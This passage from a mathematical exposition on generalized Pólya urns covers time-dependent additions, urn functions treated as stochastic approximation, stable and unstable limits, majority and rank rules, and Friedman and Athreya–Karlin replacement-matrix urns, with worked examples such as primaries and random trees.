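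By contrast, knowing only the colour of the hundredth draw helps predict the final share as much as knowing only the colour of the first, mainly because the hundredth draw reflects the 99 before it. The variance calculation avoids counting the same influence twice by including, for each draw, only the variance that earlier draws did not already explain.

The sizes of the later steps still add up to infinity, but steps up and down mostly cancel. The variance of their net effect depends on the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which is finite. Once the urn holds N balls, the share's net movement from then on has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√(N + 1)). With 10,000 balls, that limit is half a percentage point, however long the draws continue.

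### When the additions change over time

The change in the urn's proportions from one draw to the next need not shrink if the number of balls added grows along with the urn. Pemantle worked out what happens in this case in *A time-dependent version of Pólya's urn* (1990), and illustrated the model with American presidential primaries, in which states of different sizes vote one after another.

Suppose the balls in an urn represent delegates, and the starting balls represent the initial support for two candidates. Each candidate's chance of winning the next state equals their share so far, and the winner takes all its delegates. If the urn holds T balls and a state adds a more, switching the winner of that state changes a candidate's average final share by a/(T + a). If the initial support is worth 40 delegates and the first state has 40 more, that state's result changes the average final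 share by 1/2. A state with 400 delegates that votes after the total has reached 3,600 changes it by only 1/10, though it is ten times as large.

*Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (Sidorova, 2018) shows that if each delegate in a state went to a candidate independently, rather than by the winner-takes-all rule, neither candidate's share could tend to 1.

With the whole addition in one colour, the long-run outcome depends on δ_n, the ratio of the nth addition to the contents before it. The product x(1 − x) measures how mixed the urn is. It equals 1/4 at an even split and 0 when one colour has everything. The variance of the nth step is x(1 − x) × (δ_n/(1 + δ_n))². The average of x² rises by this amount and the average of x stays the same, so each draw multiplies the average of x(1 − x) by

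1 − (δ_n/(1 + δ_n))².

If the sum of δ_n² is infinite, these factors multiply to zero. The share still converges, but its limit must then almost surely be 0 or 1. If the sum is finite, the average of x(1 − x) stays above zero, and in some runs both colours keep a positive share. (Pemantle's survey misprints the limit in this theorem as 1. The rule treats both colours alike, so 0 must be possible too, and Sidorova (2018), in *Time-dependent Pólya urn*, gives the correct statement.)

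For constant additions, δ_n is roughly 1/n. The squares have a finite sum, and the limit almost surely lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose instead that the nth draw adds n balls. After n draws the urn holds about n²/2, so δ_n is roughly 2/n and the squares again have a finite sum. Some runs therefore keep both colours, but others do not. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first draw is red, the chance of drawing the black ball next is 1/3, then 1/5, 1/8, 1/12 and so on while only red is drawn. These chances shrink so fast that black may never be drawn, and in about 29% of runs the colour drawn first gets every later draw.

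### Additions that double

If every draw doubles the number of balls, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour gains two balls, then four, then eight. δ_n is always 1, so the sum of squares is infinite, and the share almost surely tends to 0 or 1.

| Additions, starting from one ball of each colour | Change in red's average final share if the first draw is forced | The same for the hundredth draw | Final share of red |
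|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | 1/3 | about 1/100 | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, … | 1/3 | about 1/50 | 0 or 1 in some runs, in between in others |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |

When each draw doubles the number of balls in the urn, recent draws outweigh early ones. The colour drawn last always holds more than half the urn, and the last three draws added seven eighths of the balls. After ten reds in a row, black has one ball in 2,048. If that ball is drawn, black then has 2,049 of the 4,096 balls, a majority. In the ordinary urn, a black draw after ten reds is far more likely, at one in twelve, but it only raises black's share to 2/13.

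From some point on, every draw is the same colour. Each draw of a colour, red or black, takes its share above one half, so the share cannot tend to 0 if that colour keeps coming up. One of the two shares must tend to 0, so that colour must eventually stop coming up. A late draw of the trailing colour would change the shares as much as an early one, but its chance halves with every draw of the leading colour.

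Because the final share is 0 or 1, a colour's current share equals its chance of taking over. After the first draw, the colour drawn has three of the four balls, so it takes over with probability 3/4. In the ordinary urn, the colour drawn first has the same chance of ending in the majority. In about 58% of runs, the other colour is never drawn.

Sidorova also studied growth rates between constant additions and doubling. In 2007, Pemantle knew of no sharp test for whether the share has any chance of ending at 0 or 1. Sidorova found that, for additions that grow smoothly, the share has such a chance when the reciprocals of the urn's successive sizes have a finite sum. Growth like log n in the nth addition is too slow for this, but growth like (log n)² is fast enough. If additions grow like e^√n or faster, the share is certain to end at 0 or 1, and if they grow exponentially, one colour is certain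 to get every draw from some point on. Sidorova could not say whether, when growth is slower than exponential, a colour's share can tend to 0 while the colour keeps being drawn.

Growth by a fixed percentage has the opposite effect over a limited number of draws. Fanti and colleagues prove that if a cryptocurrency pays out a fixed total over a fixed number of blocks, rewards that grow by a constant percentage keep holders' shares closest to where they started. If the hypothetical Bitcoin from earlier starts with 50 coins and pays out 50,000 more over 1,000 blocks, and a holder begins with a third of the coins, equal rewards give that holder's final share a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. Rewards that add about 0.7% to the pool each time reduce it to 10 points. With these growing rewards, the first block pays about a third of a coin and the last about 345, so no block has much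 more influence than another.

If rewards kept growing at that rate forever, one holder would end up with nearly all the coins, as Tang shows for geometric growth. But the spread would take about 14,600 blocks to exceed the spread that equal rewards produce, and by then there would be more than 10⁴³ times as many coins as at the start.

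## Which compositions can last when the draw rule changes

Larger additions change how far each draw moves red's share, but the share doesn't rise or fall on average, because the chance of red still equals red's share. The share drifts when that chance differs from it. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, studied an urn that gains one ball at each step, red with probability f(x) and black otherwise, where x is red's current share and f is called the urn function.

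Let f(x) be the probability that the next ball added is red when red makes up a fraction x of the urn. The Pólya urn has f(x) = x, and choosing the colour by a fair coin flip gives f(x) = 1/2. A third rule samples three balls with replacement and adds one ball of whichever colour came up at least twice. Three reds have probability x³ and exactly two reds have probability 3x²(1 − x), so f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Under this rule, when red makes up 60% of the urn, the next ball added has a 64.8% chance of being red.

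An urn that is 60% red and gains red balls 64.8% of the time cannot stay at 60%. For a smooth urn function f, a red share x can last only if f(x) = x, meaning that the probability of adding a red ball equals the current red share. Some of these shares attract the urn's composition and others repel it.

### Drift, noise and logarithmic time

Suppose the urn holds N balls. As in the Pólya urn, a red ball raises red's share by (1 − x)/(N + 1) and a black one lowers it by x/(N + 1). Either way, the change equals

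(F(x) + noise)/(N + 1), with F(x) = f(x) − x.

F(x) is the drift, the direction the share moves on average. The noise is 1 − f(x) after a red ball and −f(x) after a black one, and averages to zero. For the majority rule at 60%, the drift is 0.048, while the noise is either 0.352 or −0.648. The noise is therefore much larger than the drift on any one draw, but over many draws the drift keeps the same sign and the noise mostly cancels.

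Processes of this form are called stochastic approximations. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced them in 1951 to find the input at which an unknown function takes a given value, when every measurement contains a random error. Their method corrects the guess after each measurement, by smaller and smaller amounts. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) explains the two conditions on the step sizes. Their sum must be infinite, so that the guess can move as far as it needs to, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the errors don't accumulate. Steps of size 1/n meet both conditions.

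As the urn doubles from N balls to 2N, the step sizes 1/(N + 1), 1/(N + 2) and so on up to 1/(2N) add up to about log 2, or 0.69, whatever N is. The drift therefore has as much effect between 100 and 200 balls as between one million and two million. The noise has less effect in larger urns, because its total over the doubling has a standard deviation of at most 1/√(8N), which is 3.5 percentage points starting from 100 balls and 0.035 points starting from a million.

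If we measure time by t = log N, the share of a large urn therefore nearly follows the differential equation

dx/dt = F(x),

and the match improves as the urn grows. For the fair coin, F(x) = 1/2 − x, and the solution halves its distance from one half each time the urn doubles.

For the majority rule, F(x) = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), and solving the equation gives N proportional to (2x − 1)²/(x(1 − x)). An urn that starts 60% red has to grow about 43-fold to become 90% red, and one that starts 51% red has to grow about 4,400-fold.

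These figures assume that the urn is already large. With 1,000 balls, the remaining random variation in the share has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so a share of 60% is fairly safe. With ten balls, the standard deviation can be as high as 16 points, and black could easily take the lead. As Franchini notes, the starting share alone does not determine the path.

### Why the share converges

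If f is continuous, the drift is zero for at least one share x from 0 to 1 inclusive, because it cannot be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 1. Hill and colleagues proved that the share almost surely converges to a point of zero drift. If there are several such points, different runs can converge to different ones.

Renlund's proof begins by showing that the running total of the noise converges, because its variances have a finite sum, as in the Pólya urn. From some draw onwards, the noise can therefore move the share by no more than, say, a tenth of a percentage point in total.

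Suppose the drift is below −0.01 everywhere between 60% and 70%. A share in this range can't stay there, because its total drift would be below −0.01 × (1/N + 1/(N + 1) + …), which decreases without limit. The noise can raise the share by only a tenth of a percentage point, so it must leave at the bottom unless it starts within that distance of the top. Once it falls below 60%, it can't climb back to 70%.

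The share must converge. If it swung forever between two levels, it would cross every value between them in both directions infinitely often, so the drift would have to be zero throughout that range. Only the noise could then move the share there, and the noise has settled. The limit must have zero drift, because anywhere else the drift would eventually move the share away.

Doob's theorem gave the same conclusion for the Pólya urn but requires a martingale, whereas this proof requires only a continuous urn function and steps that shrink at the right rate.

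### Points that attract and points that repel

A point p is stable if the drift is positive just below it and negative just above it, so that nearby shares move towards it. At an unstable point, the signs are reversed. If f has a slope at p, the point is stable when the slope is less than 1 and unstable when it is greater than 1.

The share converges to a stable point p in some runs, provided it can get near p while the urn is large. Suppose the drift points towards p from everywhere within a distance d, and the share is within d/2 of p. The drift reduces the squared distance from p on average, and in a large urn the noise adds little to it. The share can escape only if the squared distance rises from at most d²/4 to d². Since its average stays near d²/4 or below, this happens in at most about a quarter of runs. Renlund's version of this argument allows for the noise and gives a chance of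 at least 2/3 that the share never leaves. If it never leaves, it must converge to p, the only point of zero drift within reach.

Some urns can't reach all their stable points. Renlund gives an example in which f(x) = 0 whenever red has half the urn or less, and f has a stable point above one half. An urn that starts with a red minority never gains another red ball, so the red share falls to zero. Hill and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that f is strictly between 0 and 1 everywhere. The share then has a positive probability of converging to each stable point, whatever the starting contents. Benaim and Hirsch (1995) point out in *Dynamics of Morse-Smale urn processes* that even a start very close to one stable point therefore does not guarantee that the share will end there, although the chance of ending elsewhere may be tiny.

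The share almost surely does not converge to an unstable point strictly between 0 and 1. Without noise, a share that started exactly at such a point would stay there, so the proof has to show that noise pushes it away. Pemantle proved this in 1990 by looking at distances of order 1/√N from the point, where N is the current number of balls in the urn. The combined noise from all later draws is typically of that size.

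The noise still to come has a total variance of order 1/N, and the drift can only add to the share's distance from the unstable point. If the share stayed within c/√N of that point forever, its squared distance could never exceed c²/N. For small enough c, this is too little to match the variance, so the share must leave the band in at least half of all runs. The drift then carries it further away. To bring it halfway back, the noise would have to overcome a gap of about its own typical size, and there is a fixed chance that it never does.

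The share therefore has at least some fixed chance of escaping the unstable point for good, however large the urn is. This rules out convergence to that point, because in a run that did converge there, the chance of a later escape, given the draws so far, would have to shrink to zero.

The proof fails at 0 and 1, where the noise disappears. Suppose we sample two balls with replacement and add a red ball if at least one of them is red. Then f(x) = 2x − x², and the drift x(1 − x) is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. Zero is therefore unstable, but when red is very rare, almost every draw adds a black ball and the noise is weak. Renlund shows that red's share still cannot converge to zero. If the urn has R red balls, the chance that red's share falls by some fixed proportion before it doubles is at most a constant divided by R. Each doubling of the share also at least doubles R, so this bound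 shrinks geometrically. Once R is large, red's share will very probably keep doubling until red is no longer rare. The share then tends to 1.

### When the drift touches zero without changing sign

The drift can also fall to zero at a point, called a touchpoint, and then become positive again as the share increases. The drift pushes the share towards the touchpoint from below, but if noise carries the share across, the drift pushes it further away. The share can therefore converge to the touchpoint only by staying below it from some draw onwards.

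Hill and colleagues left open whether the share can converge to a touchpoint. Pemantle (1991), in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, found that the answer depends on how steeply the drift falls to zero. Suppose the drift is about K(p − x) when the share x is just below the touchpoint p. By the differential equation, the gap between the share and p then shrinks like N^(−K), while the remaining noise shrinks like N^(−1/2). If K is less than 1/2, the gap shrinks more slowly than the noise, and the share has some chance of never crossing p. If K is greater than 1/2, the noise eventually exceeds the gap and pushes the share across.

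At 10,000 balls, for instance, the noise still to come has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. The gap is much larger than this when K = 1/4, since N^(−1/4) is 0.1, and much smaller when K = 1, since N^(−1) is 0.0001.

If f is smooth, its graph is tangent to the diagonal at a touchpoint, so K = 0 and convergence there is possible but extremely slow. For example, f(x) = x + (1 − x)(x − 1/2)² has a touchpoint at one half and a stable point at 1. Red's share drifts upwards everywhere except at these two points, and it ends at one half in some runs and at 1 in the others. The urn must grow about 43-million-fold for the drift to take the share from 40% to 45%. Someone who watched an urn stay near 45% for its last million draws could not tell whether the share was still moving, or whether it would ever cross one half and move towards 1.

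The threshold of 1/2 also matters at stable points, where it determines how long the early draws affect the share. Suppose the drift near a stable point p is about −K(x − p). A gap between x and p left by the early draws then shrinks like N^(−K). If K exceeds 1/2, this gap becomes negligible next to the noise from recent draws, and *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) shows that the remaining fluctuations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of order 1/√N. At K = 1/2, the fluctuations are larger by a factor of order √(log N). If K is below 1/2, the gap shrinks more slowly than the noise, so the share's distance from p at any given size mostly reflects the early draws, although their effect still vanishes eventually.

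### The Pólya urn as a borderline case

In the Pólya urn, f(x) = x, so the drift is zero everywhere and no share attracts or repels its neighbours. Only noise moves the share, and every share is a candidate for the limit. Because no drift holds the share at any particular value, the escape argument for unstable points also applies here. It shows that the limit equals any given value with probability zero, as the beta distribution also implies.

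A very small change to the rule can remove this random limit. Suppose each new ball follows the Pólya rule with probability 99% and a fair coin toss otherwise. Then F(x) = 0.01 × (1/2 − x), and the share almost surely converges to one half. Replacing the coin toss with the majority color of three sampled balls gives F(x) = 0.01 × x(1 − x)(2x − 1), and the share almost surely tends to 0 or 1.

But these limits are a poor guide to any urn that someone could run, because they concern an infinite number of draws, and how many draws it takes to get close to them depends on the strength of the drift. With the occasional coin toss, the gap between red's share and one half shrinks like N^(−0.01). The drift closes only about 12% of the gap while the urn grows from two balls to a million, and the urn must grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, to halve it. With the occasional majority vote, the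 urn must grow by a factor of about 10^163 for the drift to raise red's share from 60% to 90%. Over a million draws, the beta distribution of the ordinary Pólya urn describes both urns much better than their own limits do.

### Following the majority

When each added ball takes the majority colour of three drawn balls, the drift x(1 − x)(2x − 1) is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope of f is 3/2 at the even split and 0 at each end, so the even split is unstable and the ends are stable. One colour's share almost surely tends to 1. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, both are equally likely to dominate.

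Now let each newcomer follow the sampled majority only with probability p, and do the opposite otherwise. The economists Giovanni Dosi, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski proposed this version in 1994 as a model of competing products. Franchini and Balzan (2022), in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns*, give its urn function as

f(x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³).

At the even split, the slope of f is now (3/2)(2p − 1). This equals 1 when p = 5/6. If p is lower, one half is stable and it is the only point of zero drift, so any early lead fades. It is therefore enough for slightly more than one newcomer in six to go against the majority. If p is higher, one half is unstable, and the share converges to one of two stable points:

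x = (1 ± √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1)))/2.

At p = 0.9, the fraction under the root is 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, and the lasting shares are about 0.85 and 0.15. If 85.4% of the balls are red, a sample of three has a red majority about 94.2% of the time. The next ball is then red with probability 0.9 × 0.942 + 0.1 × 0.058, or about 0.854, which matches the current share of red.

| Chance of following the majority | Lasting shares | Growth of the urn that halves a small gap |
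|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% and 50% | about 1,000-fold |
| 84% | 62% and 38% | about 34-million-fold |
| 90% | 85% and 15% | 5.7-fold |
| 95% | 94% and 6% | 2.7-fold |
| 100% | 100% and 0% | 2-fold |

The last column follows from the slope of the drift at the lasting share and ignores the noise. The drift is weak on both sides of the 5/6 threshold, so close to it, telling which side an urn is on takes an enormous number of draws. An early lead that has lasted thousands of draws could be permanent, as at p = 0.84, or slowly fading, as at p = 0.8.

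When p is above 5/6 but below 1, both colours keep appearing forever and one colour eventually stays ahead, as in the Pólya urn. But the early draws decide much less than they do there. With p = 0.9, they only determine which colour ends up with 85%. A run that reaches 55% red in a large urn and a run that reaches 99% red will very probably both end at 85% red. Franchini and Balzan add that either colour can win from any fixed starting contents, but that the chance of ending at the stable point further from the starting share falls exponentially with the initial number of balls.

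The number of balls in the sample also matters. If each new ball copies the colour of one earlier ball with probability p and otherwise takes the other colour, then f(x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x. For any p below 1, this straight line crosses the diagonal only at one half, so no lead lasts. (Friedman's urn, which adds balls of both colours after each draw, also has a straight line.) With p = 0.9, sampling one ball leads to an even split, while sampling three leads to a split of 85% to 15%. The results differ because a majority of three exaggerates the lead. When 60% of the balls are red, a single sampled ball is red 60% of the time, but a majority of three is red 64.8% of the time.

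Larger samples exaggerate the urn's majority more, so the threshold falls. For samples of five, the slope of the majority probability at one half is 15/8, so the even split becomes unstable when p exceeds 23/30, or about 77%. As the sample grows, the threshold approaches 50% and the lasting shares approach p and 1 − p.

In *Nonlinear Randomized Urn Models* (2013), Laruelle and Pagès found a similar transition in two-colour urns where a function distorts the chance of drawing each colour. A concave function, which favours the rarer colour, gives a single equilibrium. A convex function can give either one attracting point or two separated by a repelling point, depending on the rest of the rule. The work has applications to clinical trials.

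### Rules that depend only on rank

A very large sample almost always shows which colour is ahead, so the size of its lead hardly matters. Lists of the most downloaded songs can have a similar effect if people choose by position and don't see the counts. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer dynamics* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) studies rules that depend only on rank.

Suppose the colour in front gains the next ball with probability 0.7, however small its lead, and a tie goes either way with equal chance. The urn function is then 0.3 below one half and 0.7 above it. Hill and colleagues' results cover functions with such a jump, but a simpler argument also works. The leader's margin grows by one ball with probability 0.7 and shrinks by one with probability 0.3. Starting from a margin of one, this random walk has a 3/7 chance of ever reaching zero, so each time a colour takes the lead,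 it keeps it forever with probability 4/7. Almost surely some lead eventually lasts, and the leader's share then tends to 0.7 by the law of large numbers.

Under the rank rule, the colour that gains the first ball from a tied start ends ahead with probability 4/7 + (3/7 × 1/2), or about 79%. This is close to the 75% for a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour. Later on, however, a small lead is much more secure under the rank rule. A lead of ten balls has only about a 0.02% chance of ever being lost, whatever the size of the urn. In a Pólya urn of 10,000 balls, a colour that leads by ten has only about a 54% chance of ending ahead. The rank rule also caps the leader's share at 70%.

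The share can converge to a point where f jumps, even if f(x) = x does not hold there. If the colour with fewer balls gains the next ball with probability 0.7, then f jumps from 0.7 to 0.3 at one half, and f(x) = x has no solution where f is continuous. The share still converges to one half because the drift points towards it from both sides.

Analytis and colleagues also allow many items of unequal appeal. If a higher rank helps an item enough in every pair of items, the ranking almost surely stops changing. If every item always has some chance of gaining more than all the others, a ranking without ties can be final exactly when each item gains faster, on average, than the one ranked just below it.

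Suppose song A gets 80% of new downloads when it is on top. If song B gets 55% when it is on top, either song can stay there forever. If B gets only 45%, A catches up and only A can stay on top. A less appealing song can therefore hold first place permanently, but only if the boost from being on top outweighs the difference in appeal.

### More than two colours

With two colours, one colour's share moves along a line. Drift can't make it cycle, because the share would have to pass through the same values in both directions, and the drift at each value points only one way. With three colours, the composition is a point in a triangle and can move in a loop.

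The step equation is the same as before, but each colour now has its own drift. *Phase transitions in non-linear urns with interacting types*, a paper on urns whose colours influence one another, gives the usual stability test, which uses the matrix of the drift's partial derivatives. A point of zero drift is stable if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a negative real part, and unstable if any has a positive real part.

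Suppose each colour promotes its own growth and slows that of one other colour, as in rock-paper-scissors: red slows green, green slows blue, and blue slows red. With suitable strengths, the even split is unstable and the shares circle around it forever. Each loop multiplies the size of the urn by the same factor. If that factor is ten, a loop that starts at 1,000 balls ends at 10,000, and the next ends at 100,000. Late loops take so many draws that an observer could easily mistake part of one for a settled composition.

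Benaim and Hirsch proved that the urn's composition almost surely never converges to an unstable cycle, just as it never converges to an unstable point, as long as there is enough noise in every direction. For typical smooth three-colour urns, they showed that the composition approaches either a stable point or a stable cycle, and that it has a positive probability of approaching each one if no colour's chance ever falls to zero. With four or more colours, the differential equation can also have chaotic solutions.

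*Vertex-Reinforced Random Walks and a Conjecture of Pemantle* (Benaïm, 1997) gives a result that covers urns with any number of colours. It describes the set of all compositions that the urn keeps coming close to. Almost surely, this set is connected, and a solution of the differential equation that starts in the set stays in it. From any composition in the set, one can also return to that composition by following the equation for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps in between. Both single points of zero drift and cycles meet these conditions.

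We can rule out cycles by finding a Lyapunov function, a continuous quantity that decreases along every non-constant solution. A solution that went round a loop would bring the quantity back to its starting value, which is impossible if it keeps decreasing. If there are only finitely many points of zero drift, the urn then has to converge to one of them. With two colours and a continuous drift F, minus the integral of F is always a Lyapunov function.

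With more colours, a Lyapunov function exists when the two colours in every pair help each other equally. Let R_ij > 0 measure how much colour j helps colour i, and let colour i's chance of gaining the next ball be proportional to its share x_i times the total help it receives, h_i = R_i1 x_1 + R_i2 x_2 + …. The average help across the urn is H = x_1 h_1 + x_2 h_2 + …. If R_ij = R_ji for every pair, Benaïm's calculation for random walks also applies here. It shows that H rises along every solution that moves, at a rate proportional to the variance of the help that different balls receive, so −H is a Lyapunov function and the shares can't cycle. Pemantle had conjectured that the corresponding random walks would converge to points of zero drift even without this symmetry, but Benaïm constructed a counterexample.

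## Adding other colours or unequal numbers of balls

The share of each colour in a Pólya urn has a random limit only because each draw adds balls of the drawn colour alone, and the same number for either colour. If a draw also adds a few balls of the other colour, or if red gains slightly more per draw than black, the share tends to a fixed value instead. The early draws then affect only how the share approaches that value, although their effect can last longer than anyone could keep drawing.

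### Replacement matrices

A replacement matrix lists the balls added to the urn after each draw, not counting the drawn ball, which is put back. The entry in row i and column j is the number of balls of colour j added when the drawn ball has colour i. With red listed before black, the ordinary Pólya urn has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). An urn that always gains a ball of the colour not drawn has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The diagonal entries show how strongly each colour reinforces itself, and the others show how many balls of other colours it adds.

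In 1949 Bernard Friedman studied urns with rows (α, β) and (β, α), in which each draw adds α balls of the drawn colour and β of the other. If red's share is x, an average draw adds αx + β(1 − x) red balls out of α + β. Subtracting red's current share from its fraction of the new balls gives the drift:

F(x) = (αx + β(1 − x))/(α + β) − x = (2β/(α + β)) × (1/2 − x).

For any β above zero, the drift is zero only at one half and points towards it from both sides, so the share almost surely converges to one half. David Freedman proved this in 1965, before the general theory of drift existed. Pemantle notes that the result is counterintuitive to people who have just got used to the Pólya urn. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, they expect a random limit or a takeover by one colour.

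A short argument by Donald Ornstein helps explain the result. Suppose α = 2 and β = 1. Even if every draw were red, only 2/3 of the new balls would be red, so red's share cannot stay above 2/3 in the long run. That means at most about 2/3 of the draws are red, which limits red to about 5/9 of the new balls. Repeating the step lowers the limit to 14/27, and further repetitions bring it towards 1/2. The same limits apply to black, so both shares must approach 1/2.

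Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs Pólya*, adapted this argument to an urn that follows Friedman's rule on a random fraction p of the draws and Pólya's on the rest. The share still converges to one half, however small p is. They simulated this urn with p = 5%, starting from one ball of each colour. A Friedman draw added one ball of each colour, and a Pólya draw added one of the drawn colour. After 2,000 draws the shares still varied widely between runs, and after 20 million they were only somewhat more concentrated around one half. The drift is so weak that ten thousand times as many draws reduce the gap between the share and one half only to about 42% of its former size.

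### How long an early lead lasts

To see how fast an imbalance fades in Friedman's urn, let D be red's lead in balls. Each draw changes D by α − β, upwards if the ball is red and downwards if it is black. After n draws the urn holds about (α + β)n balls, so the average change in D at the next draw is ρD/n, where

ρ = (α − β)/(α + β).

A lead therefore grows like n^ρ while the urn grows like n, so the imbalance in the share shrinks like n^(ρ − 1). When ρ is between 0 and 1, the leading colour tends to get further ahead in balls while its share falls towards one half.

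Later draws also create leads of their own by chance. The random part of the kth draw has a variance of about (α − β)² once the urn is nearly balanced, and by the nth draw the lead it created has grown by a factor of (n/k)^ρ. Adding up the variances gives

(α − β)² × n^(2ρ) × (1 + 1/2^(2ρ) + 1/3^(2ρ) + … + 1/n^(2ρ)).

If ρ is greater than 1/2, the sum in brackets stays bounded as n grows, and its early terms make up most of it. If ρ is less than 1/2, the sum grows without limit and recent draws contribute most of the variance, which is about (α − β)²n/(1 − 2ρ). Since ρ = 1/2 when α = 3β, the early draws determine the later lead only if each draw adds more than three times as many balls of the drawn colour as of the other.

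Freedman proved that when ρ is above 1/2, D/n^ρ converges almost surely to a random value. He also proved that when ρ is 1/2 or below, the lead in a large urn is close to normally distributed, as are fluctuations near other stable points where the drift is strong enough. When ρ is below 1/2, the lead has the variance just given, regardless of the urn's starting contents.

*Functional limit theorems for multitype branching processes and generalized Pólya urns* (Janson, 2003) covers urns with any number of colours and links the three cases to different stages of the run. Below the threshold, practically all of the imbalance comes from the draws after some small fraction of n. Above it, practically all comes from the opening draws. At the threshold, the imbalance comes from the middle of the run on a logarithmic scale, where the draws from 1,000 to 10,000 count as much as those from 10,000 to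 100,000. For example, with five balls of each colour, α = 9 and β = 1, the first ten draws account for roughly 70% of the variance in the eventual lead. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first ten of a million draws account for less than 2%.

The threshold also determines whether the lead becomes permanent. When ρ exceeds 1/2, D/n^ρ approaches a random value, which Chauvin, Pouyanne and Sahnoun (2009) studied in *Limit distributions for large Pólya urns*. Its distribution has a density over the whole number line, so it equals zero with probability zero. From some draw onwards, one colour therefore stays ahead, even though its share tends to one half. When ρ is 1/2 or less, the lead keeps switching between the colours indefinitely.

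| Balls added of the drawn colour and the other | ρ | Growth of the urn that halves an early imbalance | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 | 1.4-fold | changes forever |
| 2 and 1 | 0.33 | 2.8-fold | changes forever |
| 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 4-fold | changes forever |
| 10 and 1 | 0.82 | 45-fold | eventually permanent |
| 100 and 1 | 0.98 | 2 × 10^15 | eventually permanent |
| 1,000 and 1 | 0.998 | 5 × 10^150 | eventually permanent |

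The third column is calculated from 2^((α + β)/(2β)), which accounts only for the drift. The last urn would need far more balls than there are atoms in the observable universe. If that urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first draw is red, red has 99.8% of the balls after that draw and still averages 98.5% after a million draws. The theorem about the limit is correct, but anyone who ran this urn would see the colour that got ahead by chance early on keep its majority for the whole run.

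### Shootouts and growing trees

When α = 0 and β = 1, each draw adds one ball of the other colour. Franchini calls this the "adverse-campaign" urn. It describes the number of leaves in a random tree, where each new vertex attaches to an existing vertex chosen at random. Attaching to a leaf turns it into an inner vertex, and the new vertex replaces it as a leaf, so the number of leaves stays the same. Attaching to an inner vertex adds a leaf. Half of the vertices therefore end up as leaves, whatever the starting tree.

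The same urn run backwards describes a shootout called the OK Corral process. Two groups of N cowboys shoot at each other until one group is gone, and each surviving cowboy is equally likely to land the next shot. Pemantle reports that the number of survivors, S, is of order N^(3/4), and we can recover this from ρ = −1. Played backwards, the fight is an urn that starts with S balls of one colour and none of the other and ends with N of each. The lead shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the urn, from S to about S²/(2N). Random fluctuations of order √N must cancel this remaining lead for the urn to finish level, so S²/(2N) must also be of order √N, which makes S of order N^(3/4). With 10,000 cowboys on each side, about a thousand survive. If each shot were equally likely to hit either side, whatever their numbers, only about a hundred would survive.

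*Broadcasting on random recursive trees* (2020) studies how to guess the colour of a tree's first vertex from the colours of all the vertices, without knowing which one came first. Each new vertex copies the colour of a random earlier vertex, but with probability q it takes the other colour instead. The vertex colours behave like balls in an urn that starts with a single ball and, on average, follows Friedman's rule with ρ = 1 − 2q. If q is below 1/4, the first vertex's colour keeps a better than even chance of being in the majority, however large the tree grows. If q is between 1/4 and 1/2, that chance tends to one half as the tree grows, so guessing the majority colour becomes no better than a coin toss. The colours tend to an even split in both cases, so the limiting share alone is not enough to tell whether the first colour still affects the majority.

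Franchini describes a version by Briend, Devroye and Lugosi in which each new vertex copies the colours of three earlier ones, each correctly with probability p, and takes the majority colour. The even split remains stable up to p = 5/6, but once p exceeds 2/3, the final majority gives some information about the initial majority. At p = 2/3, the slope of the urn function at the even split is 1/2, which is the value of ρ at Freedman's threshold.

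### Any matrix with positive entries

Friedman's urn tends to an even split because its rule treats the two colours alike. Suppose instead that a red draw adds six red balls and one black, while a black draw adds two red and five black. If red's share of the urn is x, a draw adds on average 6x + 2(1 − x) red balls out of seven. Red's share of the added balls equals x only when x = 2/3, so its share of the urn tends to 2/3.

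With more colours, a composition can last only if the average additions have the same proportions as the urn. Writing A_ij for the entries of the matrix, the shares must satisfy

x_1 A_1j + x_2 A_2j + … = λx_j for every colour j.

Here λ is the number of balls that an average draw adds. A vector of shares with this property is a left eigenvector of the matrix, and λ is its eigenvalue. If all the matrix's entries are positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one such vector. Krishna Athreya and Samuel Karlin proved in 1968 that the urn's shares almost surely converge to it from any starting composition.

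Their proof replaces the sequence of draws with a population that grows in continuous time. Each ball has an alarm clock, and every clock has the same small chance of ringing at any given moment. When a clock rings, the urn gains the balls listed in that ball's row, each with its own clock. Every ball is equally likely to ring next, so the contents recorded at successive rings behave exactly like the original urn. This helps because the descendants of different balls now multiply independently, which they cannot do when each draw selects only one ball.

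The average population is a sum of parts that grow like e^(λt), one for each eigenvalue λ of the matrix. The part with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, soon dominates and determines the composition. A deviation from that composition grows at the rate of a smaller eigenvalue, λ₂, so in an urn of N balls it is about N^(λ₂/λ₁) balls. For Friedman's urn the eigenvalues are α + β and α − β, so λ₂/λ₁ is ρ, and the threshold at 1/2 also applies to λ₂/λ₁ in other urns. In the urn that tends to two thirds red, the eigenvalues are 7 and 4. Their ratio, 4/7, is just above 1/2, so the early draws determine whether red's share approaches 2/3 from above or below.

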